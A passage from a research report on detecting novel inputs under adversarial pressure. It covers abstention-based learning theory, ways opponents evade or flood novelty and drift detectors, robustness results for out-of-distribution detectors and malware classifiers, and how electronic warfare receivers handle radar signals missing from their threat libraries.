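Goldwasser and colleagues used handwritten letters to test a variant that ignores labels. In one test they imitated a spammer by finding letters the classifier got wrong and repeating them many times. Any system that fixes its abstention rule in advance fails here if it accepts even one such letter. In another test they mixed capital letters into a batch for a classifier trained on lower-case ones. The variant kept accuracy high and abstained mostly on the repeated letters and the capitals.

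Waiting for a batch is often impractical, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that a late answer can still be useful. A website could screen images immediately and run the batch method every night. In their other example, hospitals might have recognized COVID-19 from an unusual cluster of lung scans, each of which looked unremarkable by itself.

### One input at a time

Many systems have to respond to each input before the next one arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed a model for this case. Before the first round, the opponent fixes a source of ordinary inputs and a true rule that gives every possible input one of two labels. Then each round goes as follows:

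1. The opponent chooses whether to inject an input of its own. It has to choose before seeing the ordinary input that would otherwise arrive.
2. The learner sees the input but gets no sign of whether it is ordinary or injected.
3. The learner gives one of the two labels or abstains.
4. The learner sees the true label.

A wrong label always counts as a mistake. An abstention counts against the learner, as a false alarm, only if the input was ordinary. The opponent may inject any number of inputs, but it can't falsify their labels.

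A defender usually wants to avoid being fooled by hostile inputs without inconveniencing ordinary users, and this scoring reflects that. However, the learner can never work out how many of its abstentions were false alarms, so it can't know its full score. Heinzler (2025) points this out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, a master's thesis that repairs some of the original proofs.

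Without abstention, the opponent can keep forcing mistakes even when the rules are very simple. Suppose that an input is harmful exactly when its measurement exceeds some unknown cutoff between 0 and 1. Such rules have d = 1, because no cutoff makes the smaller of two values harmful and the larger one harmless. The opponent first sends 0.5, and whichever label the learner gives, some cutoff makes it wrong. The opponent then keeps sending the midpoint of the range where the cutoff could still be. If it can predict the learner's answers, it can choose a cutoff in advance that makes them all wrong. Random inputs would cause far fewer mistakes, because the range of possible cutoffs would soon become so narrow that few inputs fell inside it.

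### When the learner knows what ordinary inputs look like

A learner that can abstain can keep its mistakes to a small number if it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. In the cutoff example, let the gap be the range where the cutoff could still lie. The learner knows the label of any input outside the gap. For an input inside it, the learner can choose its answer so that a mistake would at least halve the share of ordinary inputs in the gap. After about 20 mistakes, that share is below one in a million. From then on, the learner can abstain on every input in the gap and expect less than one false alarm over a million rounds. The opponent can send any number of inputs from the gap, but the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on them.

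Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extended this idea to every set of rules with a finite d. They needed a single number to play the part of the gap. Let V be the rules that the learner has not yet ruled out, and let ρ_k(V) be the chance that V still allows every combination of labels on k random ordinary inputs. Their weighted shattering potential is

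Θ(V) = ρ_0(V) + β·ρ_1(V) + β²·ρ_2(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V)

where ρ_0(V) is 1 as long as any rule remains, and β is a number the designer chooses. "Shattering" is the technical term for allowing every combination of labels. For cutoffs, the potential is simply 1 plus β times the share of ordinary inputs in the gap.

For each input, the learner computes what the potential would become under each of the two labels. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. If that label is wrong, the true label is the one with the smaller value, so every mistake cuts the potential by at least a quarter.

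The limit on mistakes follows directly. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

The limit on false alarms comes from the weights. The learner abstains only if the input could join an unusually large number of still undecided combinations. An ordinary input does this with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of false alarms over T rounds is at most 2T/β.

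For d = 1 and a million rounds, setting β to one million gives at most 48 mistakes (13.82 divided by 0.288) and at most two expected false alarms. Setting β to 100 million lowers the limit on expected false alarms to 0.02 and raises the limit on mistakes only to 64. The limits on mistakes and false alarms hold however many inputs the opponent injects, even if it adapts to everything the learner has done so far. Goel and colleagues had proved a weaker limit on mistakes, which grows as d² times the logarithm of T. They handled each value of k separately and had to start a new count of mistakes for each. Combining all values of k in one potential removes a factor of d from the limit.

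### When the ordinary inputs are hidden among the injected ones

A learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution has to infer it from a stream the opponent has contaminated. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this makes the problem much harder. Even for d = 1, there are rules for which every learner's expected total of mistakes and false alarms grows with the square root of T.

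Their proof uses a tree. With a million rounds, for example, the tree can be 1,000 levels deep, with 1,000 children at every node. The true rule labels every node on a hidden path from the root to the bottom "yes" and all other nodes "no". Here d is 1, because no pair of nodes can take all four combinations of labels. If one node lies above the other, the lower one can't be "yes" while the upper one is "no", and if they are on different branches, they can't both be "yes".

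The million rounds fall into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In the first block, the inputs are random children of the root, exactly one of which is on the path. In the second, they are random children of that node on the path, and so on down the tree. One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the opponent injected the inputs in all the others. It is impossible to tell from the stream which block contains the ordinary inputs.

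Until the learner has found the "yes" child in a block, both responses to an unfamiliar child from that block are risky. Answering "no" is wrong with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and abstaining has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being a false alarm, because this may be the ordinary block. The best policy is to abstain on every unfamiliar child until the "yes" child appears. By calculation, this produces about 430 false alarms on average. A learner given the ordinary distribution could identify the ordinary block, answer "no" there with at most one mistake, and abstain everywhere else without raising a false alarm.

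Blanchard and colleagues then determined how mistakes trade against false alarms when the distribution is unknown and the opponent fixes its injections in advance. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its expected false alarms to the order of d·T^(1−α). They also proved that, up to constant factors, no learner can beat this for every set of rules. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the possibilities look like this:

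| What the learner knows | Mistakes | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distribution known | at most 48 | at most 2 |
| Unknown, few mistakes (α = 1/3) | order of 100 | order of 10,000 |
| Unknown, balanced (α = 1/2) | order of 1,000 | order of 1,000 |
| Unknown, few false alarms (α = 2/3) | order of 10,000 | order of 100 |

The last three rows leave out constant factors, which matter at this scale. In the balanced case, the limit Blanchard and colleagues proved is about 6,900 mistakes, and they don't give the constant in the limit on false alarms. Their general lower bound has such a cautious constant that it implies only about one error in a million rounds, so the tree's 430 is a better guide to what is unavoidable. The theory is more informative about growth. With 100 times as many rounds, the balanced totals rise tenfold, while the 48 mistakes with a known distribution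 rise only to 64.

A million rounds may also contain few ordinary inputs. If the opponent injects the inputs in all but 1,000 rounds, a learner could abstain on every ordinary input and still stay within a limit of 1,000 false alarms. The guarantee is meaningful only when ordinary inputs far outnumber the limit.

If the learner estimates the ordinary distribution from the stream, the opponent can spoil the estimate. For example, the learner might measure its remaining uncertainty as the share of past inputs whose labels it could not have deduced from the others. The opponent can then send many copies of an input whose label is already known. Each copy's label can be deduced from the others, so the measured uncertainty drops toward zero even though the learner has learned nothing new.

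Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by taking a weighted sum of the undecided combinations in the stream, without dividing by the stream's length. They then rely on ordinary inputs arriving in random order, which makes the latest one equally likely to be any of the ordinary inputs so far. In any given history, only a limited number of inputs would have caused an abstention if they had come last, so the chance that the latest input is one of these falls as ordinary inputs accumulate. Giving more weight to older inputs removes a remaining logarithmic factor and makes the upper limit match the lower one.

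### Hidden labels and opponents who adapt

So far the learner has seen the true label after every round. Blanchard and colleagues also studied a form of censored feedback in which the learner doesn't see the label when it abstains. This makes no difference when the ordinary distribution is known, because their algorithm uses labels only after mistakes.

When the distribution is unknown, storing only the inputs with visible labels would make the learner's history depend on its own decisions, and the argument from random order would fail. The learner instead stores every input without its label, rules out possibilities only after mistakes, and restarts at regular intervals. Against injections fixed in advance, it achieves the same tradeoff up to constant factors, plus a number of extra false alarms proportional to d times the cube of the logarithm of 2T. For a million rounds, that cube is about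 3,050, which is more than the main term of 1,000, so the two versions become comparable only over much longer runs.

An opponent who adapts is harder to handle because the argument from random order relies on the injected inputs staying fixed when the ordinary inputs are reordered. If the opponent reacts to what it sees, a different order would have led to different injections. Blanchard and colleagues therefore run a very large collection of candidate learners, each based on a different guess about which past inputs were ordinary. One of these guesses is right. The combined system gives more weight to candidates that avoid mistakes and still give answers.

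This achieves nearly the same dependence on T, but only for sets of rules with a finite "reduction dimension", which limits how many different collections of surviving rules the observed labels can produce. The other factors are large. For classifiers that draw a flat boundary through p measurements, the limits include a term of p⁵ times the fifth power of the logarithm of T. Even with two measurements and a constant of 1, this is about 16 million mistakes in a million rounds, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that scale. For this case, Edelman and Goel have a more specialized method whose total error grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, or about 10,000 in a million rounds before constants and logarithmic factors. It is still unknown whether a learner can cope with adaptive opponents for every set of rules with a finite d.

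### How well does this fit real new classes?

In both models, a fixed true rule gives every possible input one of two labels. An injected input may look like nothing the learner has seen, but one of those labels is still correct for it. In open-set recognition, by contrast, none of the known labels is correct for an input from a new class.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) includes an experiment that shows the difference. The known data were handwritten digits from 0 to 5, the test data included all ten digits, and the task was to tell even from odd. A 7 is new to this classifier, but "odd" is still the right answer. If the task had been to name the digit, none of the six known labels would have been right for a 7. The theory therefore fits the question "is this program harmful?" much better than "which family does it belong to?" In fraud detection,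 too, the known label "fraudulent" is correct for a payment made under a new scheme.

Some of the theory still applies if the two labels are "known" and "new". All the training examples are then "known", just as all 1,000 files in the interval example were harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this kind of anomaly detection as a use of their method. The error limit becomes a limit on new inputs mistaken for known ones. It holds only if no input could belong to both a known and a new class, and a reasonably simple rule separates the two. The first requirement fails for malware that matches harmless apps in every measured feature. The limit doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the learner now sees the test batch. If a new family sits at a single value in a gap in the training data, it appears in the batch as many identical measurements.

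But the limit is a share of the batch, so a patient opponent can stay below it. At 7.6 percent of 10,000 inputs, about 760 members of a new class could get through without violating the guarantee. With a million inputs, the permitted share falls to 0.9 percent, but that is still about 9,200 inputs, and a new fraud scheme or a targeted piece of malware may need far fewer.

Blanchard and colleagues' assumptions about feedback match practice even less well. They motivate their model with computer processors that predict which way a program will branch so that they can start work early. The correct answer always arrives moments later. In the censored version of the model, the learner still sees the true label whenever it answers, so it notices every mistake. Malware analysts and banks are in nearly the opposite position, since they mainly learn the true labels of flagged cases. An algorithm that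 improves only by noticing its mistakes would improve slowly under those conditions, which the theorems don't cover.

Several other assumptions favor the defender. The known-distribution result assumes the learner can compute exact probabilities about ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel note that estimating these from samples in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows as T raised to a multiple of d. The algorithms of Blanchard and colleagues would typically need computing time exponential in d, and their limits become useless for very flexible classifiers. With d = 1,000, the balanced total for a million rounds is on the order of 32,000, and large neural networks can have a d in the millions. Most of the results also assume error-free labels. Heinzler extended the injection model to noisy labels, but only for cutoffs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if even the best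 rule is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the lowest combined rate of errors and false alarms that any method can guarantee is on the order of 10 percent.

A defender therefore can't treat the 48 mistakes or the 1,000 false alarms as forecasts for a real system. The negative results carry over to broader problems more easily. If no learner can guarantee better than square-root growth with two labels, a fixed rule and the truth revealed after every round, none can guarantee it for a problem that includes this one. However, these are worst cases, and the tree is artificial. A particular malware classifier may do much better, but its designers would need to know something about its data that rules out such cases.

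Clean data is probably valuable in practice too. In the tree, the two learners differ only in whether they already know what ordinary inputs look like. The one that knows makes one mistake, while the one that has to learn this from a stream the opponent partly controls raises about 430 false alarms. A company that keeps a protected collection of legitimate software, or a military that records its own side's radar signals, has some of the first learner's advantage. A detector that continually relearns what is normal from incoming traffic is closer to the second, and an opponent can exploit that by sending it more traffic.

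## What happens when the opponent targets the novelty detector itself?

An opponent who knows that a defender uses a novelty detector can try to defeat it in several ways, each with some drawback for the opponent. They can make the new class resemble a known harmless one, or change so gradually that no single step looks new. They can also send so many suspicious inputs that the reviewers run out of time, or influence the defender's retraining data.

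### The price of looking harmless

An opponent who creates a new class still needs it to serve a purpose. Malware must run on the victim's computer, a radar must measure its target, and a fraud must move money. Some of the features a classifier measures follow from that purpose, so the opponent can't change them without giving up part of what they wanted.

Physics limits what a radar can do while it imitates another radar. The smallest difference in distance that a radar can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth of its signal, so it needs about 10 megahertz to separate two aircraft 15 meters apart. If a military radar copies a weather radar that uses only 1 megahertz, it can no longer separate aircraft less than 150 meters apart. Imitating normal behavior limits fraud too. Someone who wants to steal $10,000 from a customer who usually makes $40 payments would need 250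 payments of that size, and each one gives the customer another chance to notice. The time of day and the type of device are easy to change, so they are weaker evidence.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues call a feature "conserved" if an attacker can't change it by itself without breaking the malicious function. In the PDF malware they studied, removing the part of a file that marks its script may disable the attack, but adding harmless content can change many features without affecting it. Defenders often train a detector against a simulated attacker who changes the features directly, within some limit on the total change. This worked for two detectors based on a file's content, but gave two based on its internal structure too little protection against real altered files. When Tong and colleagues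 barred the simulated attacker from changing conserved features, the training also worked for the structural detectors.

Standard statistical methods did not identify the conserved features, probably because features that attackers can easily change can separate past malware from harmless files just as well, as long as attackers have had no reason to change them. Conserved features aren't permanently safe either. The study included attacks that got around them, although the hardened detectors withstood those too. A feature that an attack needs to achieve its purpose is also little help in detecting attacks if harmless inputs need it too. For example, both ransomware and backup software have to encrypt files.

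### Changing slowly

An opponent can hide a new class from a detector by introducing it gradually. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 programs a company receives each week have some unusual feature, and that a new class raises this number by 5 every week. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two successive weeks by about 10, so a detector that compares each week with the previous one will probably miss the increase. After 20 weeks the number is 150, and a comparison with the first week makes the change obvious. This gradual approach is slow, and it fails if the defender keeps old data for comparison. However, comparing with old data also picks up ordinary changes in the known classes, which cause false alarms.

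Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes escape detectors that compare two windows of time. Suppose that a stream mixes data from two sources, and let f(t) be the share from the second source at time t. With unlimited data, a detector that compares two adjacent windows of length l misses a change exactly when

f(t) = f(t + l) at all times

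Each window then contains the same overall mixture, even though the data keep changing within it. If the detector compares recent data with a fixed reference window, the pattern's average must also match the reference. A steady change in one direction meets neither condition, so it escapes detection only because real samples are limited in size.

Their water-network example shows the effect in a harmless setting. They wanted to find a leak from pressure readings, which also follow daily and weekly cycles of demand. A detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows ignored the weekly cycle and mainly found the leak.

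Combining detectors helps because a change then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. In simulations, a fixed reference window of 100 examples showed no drift in one changing stream, but a window of 150 examples revealed the change in at least 90 percent of 500 runs. The lengths need to be chosen with care, because two pairs of adjacent windows, one with 100 examples per window and the other with 150, would both miss a pattern that repeats every 50 examples.

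### Flooding the reviewers

In March 2001 the FBI warned of a program that "essentially disarms intrusion detection systems", according to *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008). The program produced floods of alerts. The paper proposes limiting the number of alerts during a flood while minimizing the risk of losing an important one.

An opponent can keep reviewers from finding most novelties by flooding the detector with decoys, even if reviewers recognize every decoy they examine. Suppose that reviewers can examine 400 cases a month, and that the detector flags 40 true novelties and few enough false alarms for them to examine every flagged case. The opponent then adds 4,000 decoys that look just as suspicious. Each novelty's chance of review falls from 100 percent to about 10 percent (400/4,040), so reviewers can expect to find 4 of the 40. Examining every flagged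 case would now take about ten times as many reviews.

The damage depends on whether the 40 novelties are related. If they are unrelated frauds, about 36 succeed. If they all belong to one new malware family, reviewers still have a better than 98 percent chance of examining at least one, and understanding that one well may be enough to recognize the rest. The opponent also has to make the decoys convincing and varied. If the decoys are near copies of one another, the defender can group them and examine a few from each group.

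Reviewers who can't examine everything must prioritize, and an opponent can exploit a predictable order. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a game in which the attacker knows the defender's policy and all past reviews. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is what the defender will randomly choose to review next.

For example, suppose there are 400 alerts of type A, 400 of type B and time for 400 reviews. A missed attack causes a loss of 3 if it triggers an A alert and 1 if it triggers a B alert. If the defender reviews only the A alerts, the attacker uses type B and always causes a loss of 1. If the defender instead reviews a random 75 percent of the A alerts and a random 25 percent of the B alerts, the expected loss is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for type A and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 for type B, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either type.

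Real systems have many alert types, and unreviewed alerts carry over to later periods, so Tong and colleagues used machine learning to approximate the best policies for both sides. In case studies of fraud and network intrusion, their randomized policies nearly always beat the alternatives, even when some assumptions about the attacker were wrong. Randomizing doesn't add review time, though, so it can't offset 4,000 decoys that look just like the real novelties.

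### Influencing the training data

If a system retrains on the inputs it receives, an opponent can try to train it to treat the new class as ordinary. The opponent must get enough of its inputs into the training data, with labels that suit the attack. Human labeling makes this harder, and so does testing each retrained version on a protected set of clean data before using it.

A flood of decoys can distort a system's estimate of its normal alert rate. Tong and colleagues estimate the normal rate of false alarms from past logs, and argue that a few unrecognized attacks barely matter because nearly all alerts are false. This only works if the opponent causes few of the alerts. In the example above, 99 percent of the flagged inputs are decoys, so a system that learned its normal alert rate from that month would mostly learn how often the opponent sent decoys.

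### Defending the novelty score

Most research on defending novelty detectors uses images. The researchers alter each image slightly, often by at most 8/255 (about 3 percent) of a pixel's brightness range, in whatever way most misleads the detector. They can make new images look known or known images look new. An opponent who wants to flood reviewers with false alarms would make known images look new.

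Shao and colleagues first posed the problem in 2020. They treated six of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as known. Altering the photographs cut the AUROC for detecting the other four from 0.81 to 0.52, and their defense brought it back to 0.79. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) aimed the alterations at the novelty score rather than the predicted label, and a later version of the same defense reached only 0.52 to 0.55. The two tests used different new classes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

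HALO trains a network on altered versions of both known images and example outliers and penalizes it when a small alteration changes its output. In a simple two-dimensional example, training against one kind of alteration gave no protection against the other. This was less true on photographs, where a network hardened only as a classifier still had an AUROC of 0.59 when the new images were altered, compared with HALO's 0.68.

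*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) focuses on finding better outliers for training. It finds words close in meaning to the name of a known class, such as "nail" for "screw", and uses an image generator to turn images of that class into pictures of those things. Under attack, the average AUROC across six image collections was 0.07 with random noise as the training outliers, 0.37 with ordinary photographs and 0.66 with the generated images. The choice of outliers therefore matters even more under attack than it does without one.

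*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, which needs no retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an input, computes a score for each copy and takes the median. If the median suggests a known class, ROSS treats the input as even more familiar when the 25 scores are close together, because scores for new classes tend to vary more.

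The table gives AUROC for these systems and for two undefended ones. EXOE is a detector built on a large pretrained model of images and text. Only rows from the same test are directly comparable.

| System and test | No alteration | New images altered | Known images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 as new | 0.906 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| HALO, same test | 0.834 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.489 |
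| ROSS, average of six new image sets | 0.847 | 0.543 | 0.569 | – |
| Undefended EXOE, average of 11 image sets | 0.865 | – | – | 0.003 |
| RODEO, same 11 sets | 0.837 | – | – | 0.635 |

An AUROC near zero is far worse than guessing, because the detector ranks almost every new image as more familiar than almost every known one. The defenses prevent this, but the protected detectors are still weak, and HALO is no better than guessing when both known and new images are altered. RODEO's results also vary widely around their average. In its open-set tests, which held out 40 percent of the classes, the AUROC under attack was 0.85 for handwritten digits, 0.63 for CIFAR-10 and 0.35 for CIFAR-100.

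Users of ROSS choose how much noise to add, and more noise improves protection against attacks but worsens detection on unaltered images. With the least noise tested, its AUROC was 0.91 on unaltered images and 0.19 under the strongest attack that made new images look known. With the most noise, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. In the main tests, the alterations targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. An attack aimed at ROSS was slightly less effective, but Stoica and colleagues report this only for smaller alterations and five noisy copies.

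### Malware detectors that keep up with change

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector trained to separate malicious programs from harmless ones, not to flag new malware families. They trained it on Windows programs from March to May 2024, then updated it each month with 500 newly labeled programs and tested it on the following month's malware, over five such periods. In each month, 27 to 50 percent of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

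The study considered two kinds of attacker. One knows everything about the detector and can make small changes directly to the features it measures. The other sees only the detector's scores and has to change the program itself while keeping it working. Without a defense, the first attacker got every previously detected sample past the detector, and the second got 13 percent past it. Training on altered examples cut these rates to as low as 3.2 and 5.1 percent, respectively.

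Detectors trained against changes to the program still failed every time against direct changes to the features, and training against feature changes gave no consistent protection against changes to the program. One of the better defenses, trained against feature changes, still failed about 70 percent of the time when those changes were four times as large as in training, at a false alarm rate of 2 percent on harmless programs.

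As a defense, training on altered versions of recent malware lowered ordinary detection by at most 4 percentage points. Doing the same with the older malware cut the second attacker's success further, to about 3 percent, but lowered ordinary detection by 32 to 44 points and lengthened each monthly update from 0.24 to 18.4 hours.

These success rates cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before any alteration. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out samples that at least one version had already missed. The 13 percent figure also depends on the detector, since the same attack succeeded over 90 percent of the time against another one. Yang, Lie and Papernot found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) that attacks on a malware classifier work differently against its drift detector, so a defender who uses a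 separate drift detector beside the classifier has to test both.

### What abstention costs

Abstaining more often can also protect a classifier. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that this always involves a tradeoff between errors on ordinary inputs and errors on altered ones. They count mislabeling as an error on either kind of input, but count abstaining as an error only on ordinary inputs.

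Suppose that there are two classes, 0 and 1, which make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the inputs. Let f₀ and f₁ describe how the ordinary inputs of each class are distributed, and g₀ and g₁ how they are distributed after an attack. The classifier now starts to abstain in a region where it used to answer. Call the part where it answered 0 N₀ and the part where it answered 1 N₁. Then

rise in ordinary error = p₀ ∫_N₀ f₀ dx + p₁ ∫_N₁ f₁ dx

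fall in error under attack = p₀ ∫_N₁ g₀ dx + p₁ ∫_N₀ g₁ dx

The first line counts correct answers that the classifier no longer gives, and the second counts wrong answers that it avoids. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30 of 1,000 ordinary programs and 200 of 1,000 altered ones. The new region contains 45 of the ordinary programs, 40 of which the classifier used to label correctly, and 120 of the altered programs that it used to mislabel. Ordinary errors rise from 30 to 70, and errors under attack fall from 200 to 80. The same trade-off occurs however the defender chooses the region, as long as it contains some inputs of each kind.

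The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is less significant than it may seem. In this example, wrong labels on ordinary programs fall from 30 to 25, and only abstentions increase. The theorem also assumes that the classifier's boundary between the classes stays fixed. Better features could reduce both kinds of error at once.

Treating abstention on altered inputs as harmless is also questionable. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If it rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign that it could have read correctly, a person may have to take over. One method they examined did well on the usual measures for handwritten digits. It rejected only 1.8 percent of unaltered images, and it handled 75.5 percent of images safely when alterations could be as large as 0.4,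 with pixel values running from 0 to 1. But for 99.3 percent of the images, some alteration no larger than 0.02 made it abstain, so an opponent could flood the reviewers by slightly altering almost any ordinary input.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose penalizing rejection less as the alteration grows. In one version, the penalty for rejecting an input with an alteration of size r is (1 − r/ε)^t, where ε is the largest alteration considered and t sets how quickly the penalty falls. With ε at 0.4 and t at 1, the penalty is 0.95 for an alteration of 0.02, nearly as much as for a wrong label, and 0.25 for an alteration of 0.3. A researcher can calculate this penalty in an experiment because they have the original image, but an operator sees only the altered input and can't measure the size of the alteration.

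### From small alterations to new classes

A new class poses a harder version of that problem, because it has no original to compare with. In the image experiments, the benchmark's designers choose the new classes, and the simulated opponent can only adjust each picture slightly. A real opponent also chooses the class. It may rewrite an entire program or design a new radar signal, limited only by cost and the need for the result to work. It might also find a class that needs no alteration because the detector already accepts it.

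In other respects, the experiments give the simulated opponent too much power. It usually has full knowledge of the detector and can adjust every pixel independently, while a malware author may know little about the detector and has to produce a working program. Results from one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other, as the mixed results for PDF malware show.

A poor result on small alterations is still informative, because an opponent who can make larger changes can usually make small ones too, provided the altered input still works. A good result is much weaker evidence. It shows that the score changes little near the new images tested, but a stable score can still be wrong, and a new class can lie far from those images.

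## How do electronic warfare systems handle signals missing from their libraries?

Military aircraft and ships carry receivers to detect radar pulses and identify their sources. These receivers usually compare each signal with a threat library, a stored list of known radars and their signals. According to The National Interest's *Revealed* (2016), even advanced fighters such as the F-22 and F-35 rely on a threat library and register signals missing from it as unknown.

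### From pulses to a name

A receiver picks up pulses from every radar in range as a single stream. It measures each pulse's arrival time, direction, frequency, length and other properties. Software then sorts the pulses into groups that probably came from the same emitter (transmitting device) and compares each group with the library.

Suppose that pulses arrive at 0, 150, 850, 1,000, 1,550, 2,000, 2,250, 2,950 and 3,000 microseconds, all from the same direction and at 9.4 gigahertz. The gaps look irregular, but the stream contains one series with a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another with a pulse every 700. The software concludes that there are two radars and looks up each one. A library with only two entries, using invented values, might look like this:

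| Library entry | Frequency (gigahertz) | Time between pulses (microseconds) | Pulse length (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather radar | 9.3–9.5 | 950–1,050 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Missile radar | 9.2–9.6 | 680–720 | 0.4–0.6 |

If the pulses in the second series last 0.5 microseconds, they fit the missile radar on every measurement and get that label.

Unlike a closed-set classifier, this library can leave a signal unidentified, because a signal outside every range matches no entry. But the ranges cover only what each radar did while somebody was recording it. If the missile radar's operators change the time between pulses to 850 microseconds, the receiver reports an unknown signal. If they change it to 1,000 microseconds and lengthen the pulses to 1 microsecond, the receiver reports a weather radar. John Tranquilli, a technical director at the defense contractor BAE Systems, told Military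 Embedded Systems that a radar may come up as unknown, or as some other radar, either because it is new or because a familiar one is behaving outside its known bounds. Wider ranges would tolerate more variation, but they would also overlap more, so one signal could match several entries.

Programmable, or software-defined, radars make such changes easier. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told Congress in 2016 that "it's not that hard to modify a radar system today", because radars now use the same technologies as phones and the internet.

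Radars that change their frequency and timing with every pulse can also disrupt the step before the lookup, in which software groups pulses by emitter. Without a regular series to find, the software may split one radar's pulses among several groups or mix them with another radar's. The receiver then looks up an emitter that doesn't exist, so the result is unreliable whether or not it finds a match.

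### Modes held back for war

Foreign libraries will also lack any war reserve mode, a radar mode that a military keeps off the air until a war.

American F-35s probably encountered a signal missing from their libraries while flying along NATO's eastern edge from February to May 2022, partly to collect data on air defenses. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded their wing, described the case in Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023). Intelligence reports placed an SA-20, a Russian-made surface-to-air missile system, at a certain location, and Andrle was sure they were right. But the jet didn't identify it as an SA-20, because the system was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". The F-35 flagged the object, and troops updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft. After that, NATO aircraft could identify and locate it.

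The SA-20 was a known class that had changed, so analysts only had to attach the new signal to an existing label. Without the intelligence report, they would have had an unidentified signal. The story is also one officer's account of a success, and if the aircraft mistook other signals for familiar ones, nobody may have noticed.

### The officer and the laboratory

The older way to handle an unknown signal during a mission is to carry someone who can interpret it. In 2016, The National Interest reported that only two American combat aircraft had some ability to analyze unfamiliar signals in flight, the EA-6B Prowler and the EA-18G Growler. Both carry electronic warfare officers, who can reason about a signal's purpose even when it matches nothing in the library. For example, a radar tracking one aircraft has to return to it far more often than a radar sweeping the whole sky, so a signal that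 recurs frequently suggests that the aircraft is being tracked. However, the result depends on the officer's skill, and one person can study only so many signals in flight.

An officer's judgment helps one crew, while other aircraft have to wait until the signal enters the library. In peacetime, a specialized aircraft such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint records the signal. A laboratory then analyzes the recordings, and the results reach other aircraft through software updates. Prabhakar said that this took months and sometimes years. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a report by Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) for the research institute RAND, describes the part of the US Air Force that does this work, turning intelligence about foreign emitters into new settings for aircraft equipment. It warns that rival militaries are making their systems more complex and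 adaptable, and so harder to identify.

The delay helps an opponent who changes signals often. If an update takes six months and the opponent switches to a new signal every three, each update will describe a signal the opponent has already dropped.

### DARPA's attempt to do it in flight

DARPA tried to shorten this delay with two related programs. In July 2010 it requested proposals for Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which dealt with wireless communications. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) listed battlefield radios, command networks and the phones that set off improvised bombs among the threats. The other, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), dealt with radars.

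Two of DARPA's four stated aims for ARC concern recognition. The system should isolate an unknown radar's signals from other hostile, friendly and neutral ones, then deduce what threat the radar poses. An officer facing an unfamiliar signal does much the same, and the threat assessment can be useful even if nobody has a name for the radar. DARPA similarly wanted BLADE to detect and characterize new radio threats in the field, replacing slow manual work in laboratories.

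Little is public about how well this worked. Lockheed Martin (2016), a contractor on BLADE, announced that the system had detected, characterized and countered advanced communication threats "in minutes, not months" during airborne tests. This is the company's own claim, and it concerns speed rather than accuracy. In *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, DARPA program manager Paul Tilghman said testing had moved outside the laboratory. He predicted the technology would be available in five to ten years, but could not discuss schedules or testing methods because the subject is sensitive. DARPA lists BLADE as complete, and its public summaries of the two programs give no recognition rates.

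Tilghman also argued that such systems could work without human supervision because they can correct a bad decision almost immediately. That is more plausible when a mistake has a visible effect. If a system mistakes a missile radar for a weather radar, nothing obvious would trigger a second check.

Companies describing their own products say that related technology is already in use or on sale. Joe Ottaviano of Lockheed Martin told Military Embedded Systems in 2017 that the US Navy's new shipboard systems already had a "fair amount of intelligence" built in, and that one of them could deal with adaptive radars. DroneShield says it designed its RfAI-3 detector to identify drone signals that are in no catalog, according to the same publication's *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*. But the F-35 episode suggests that in 2022 people still updated the library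 by hand for at least one of the most advanced American aircraft.

### Tests on radio signals

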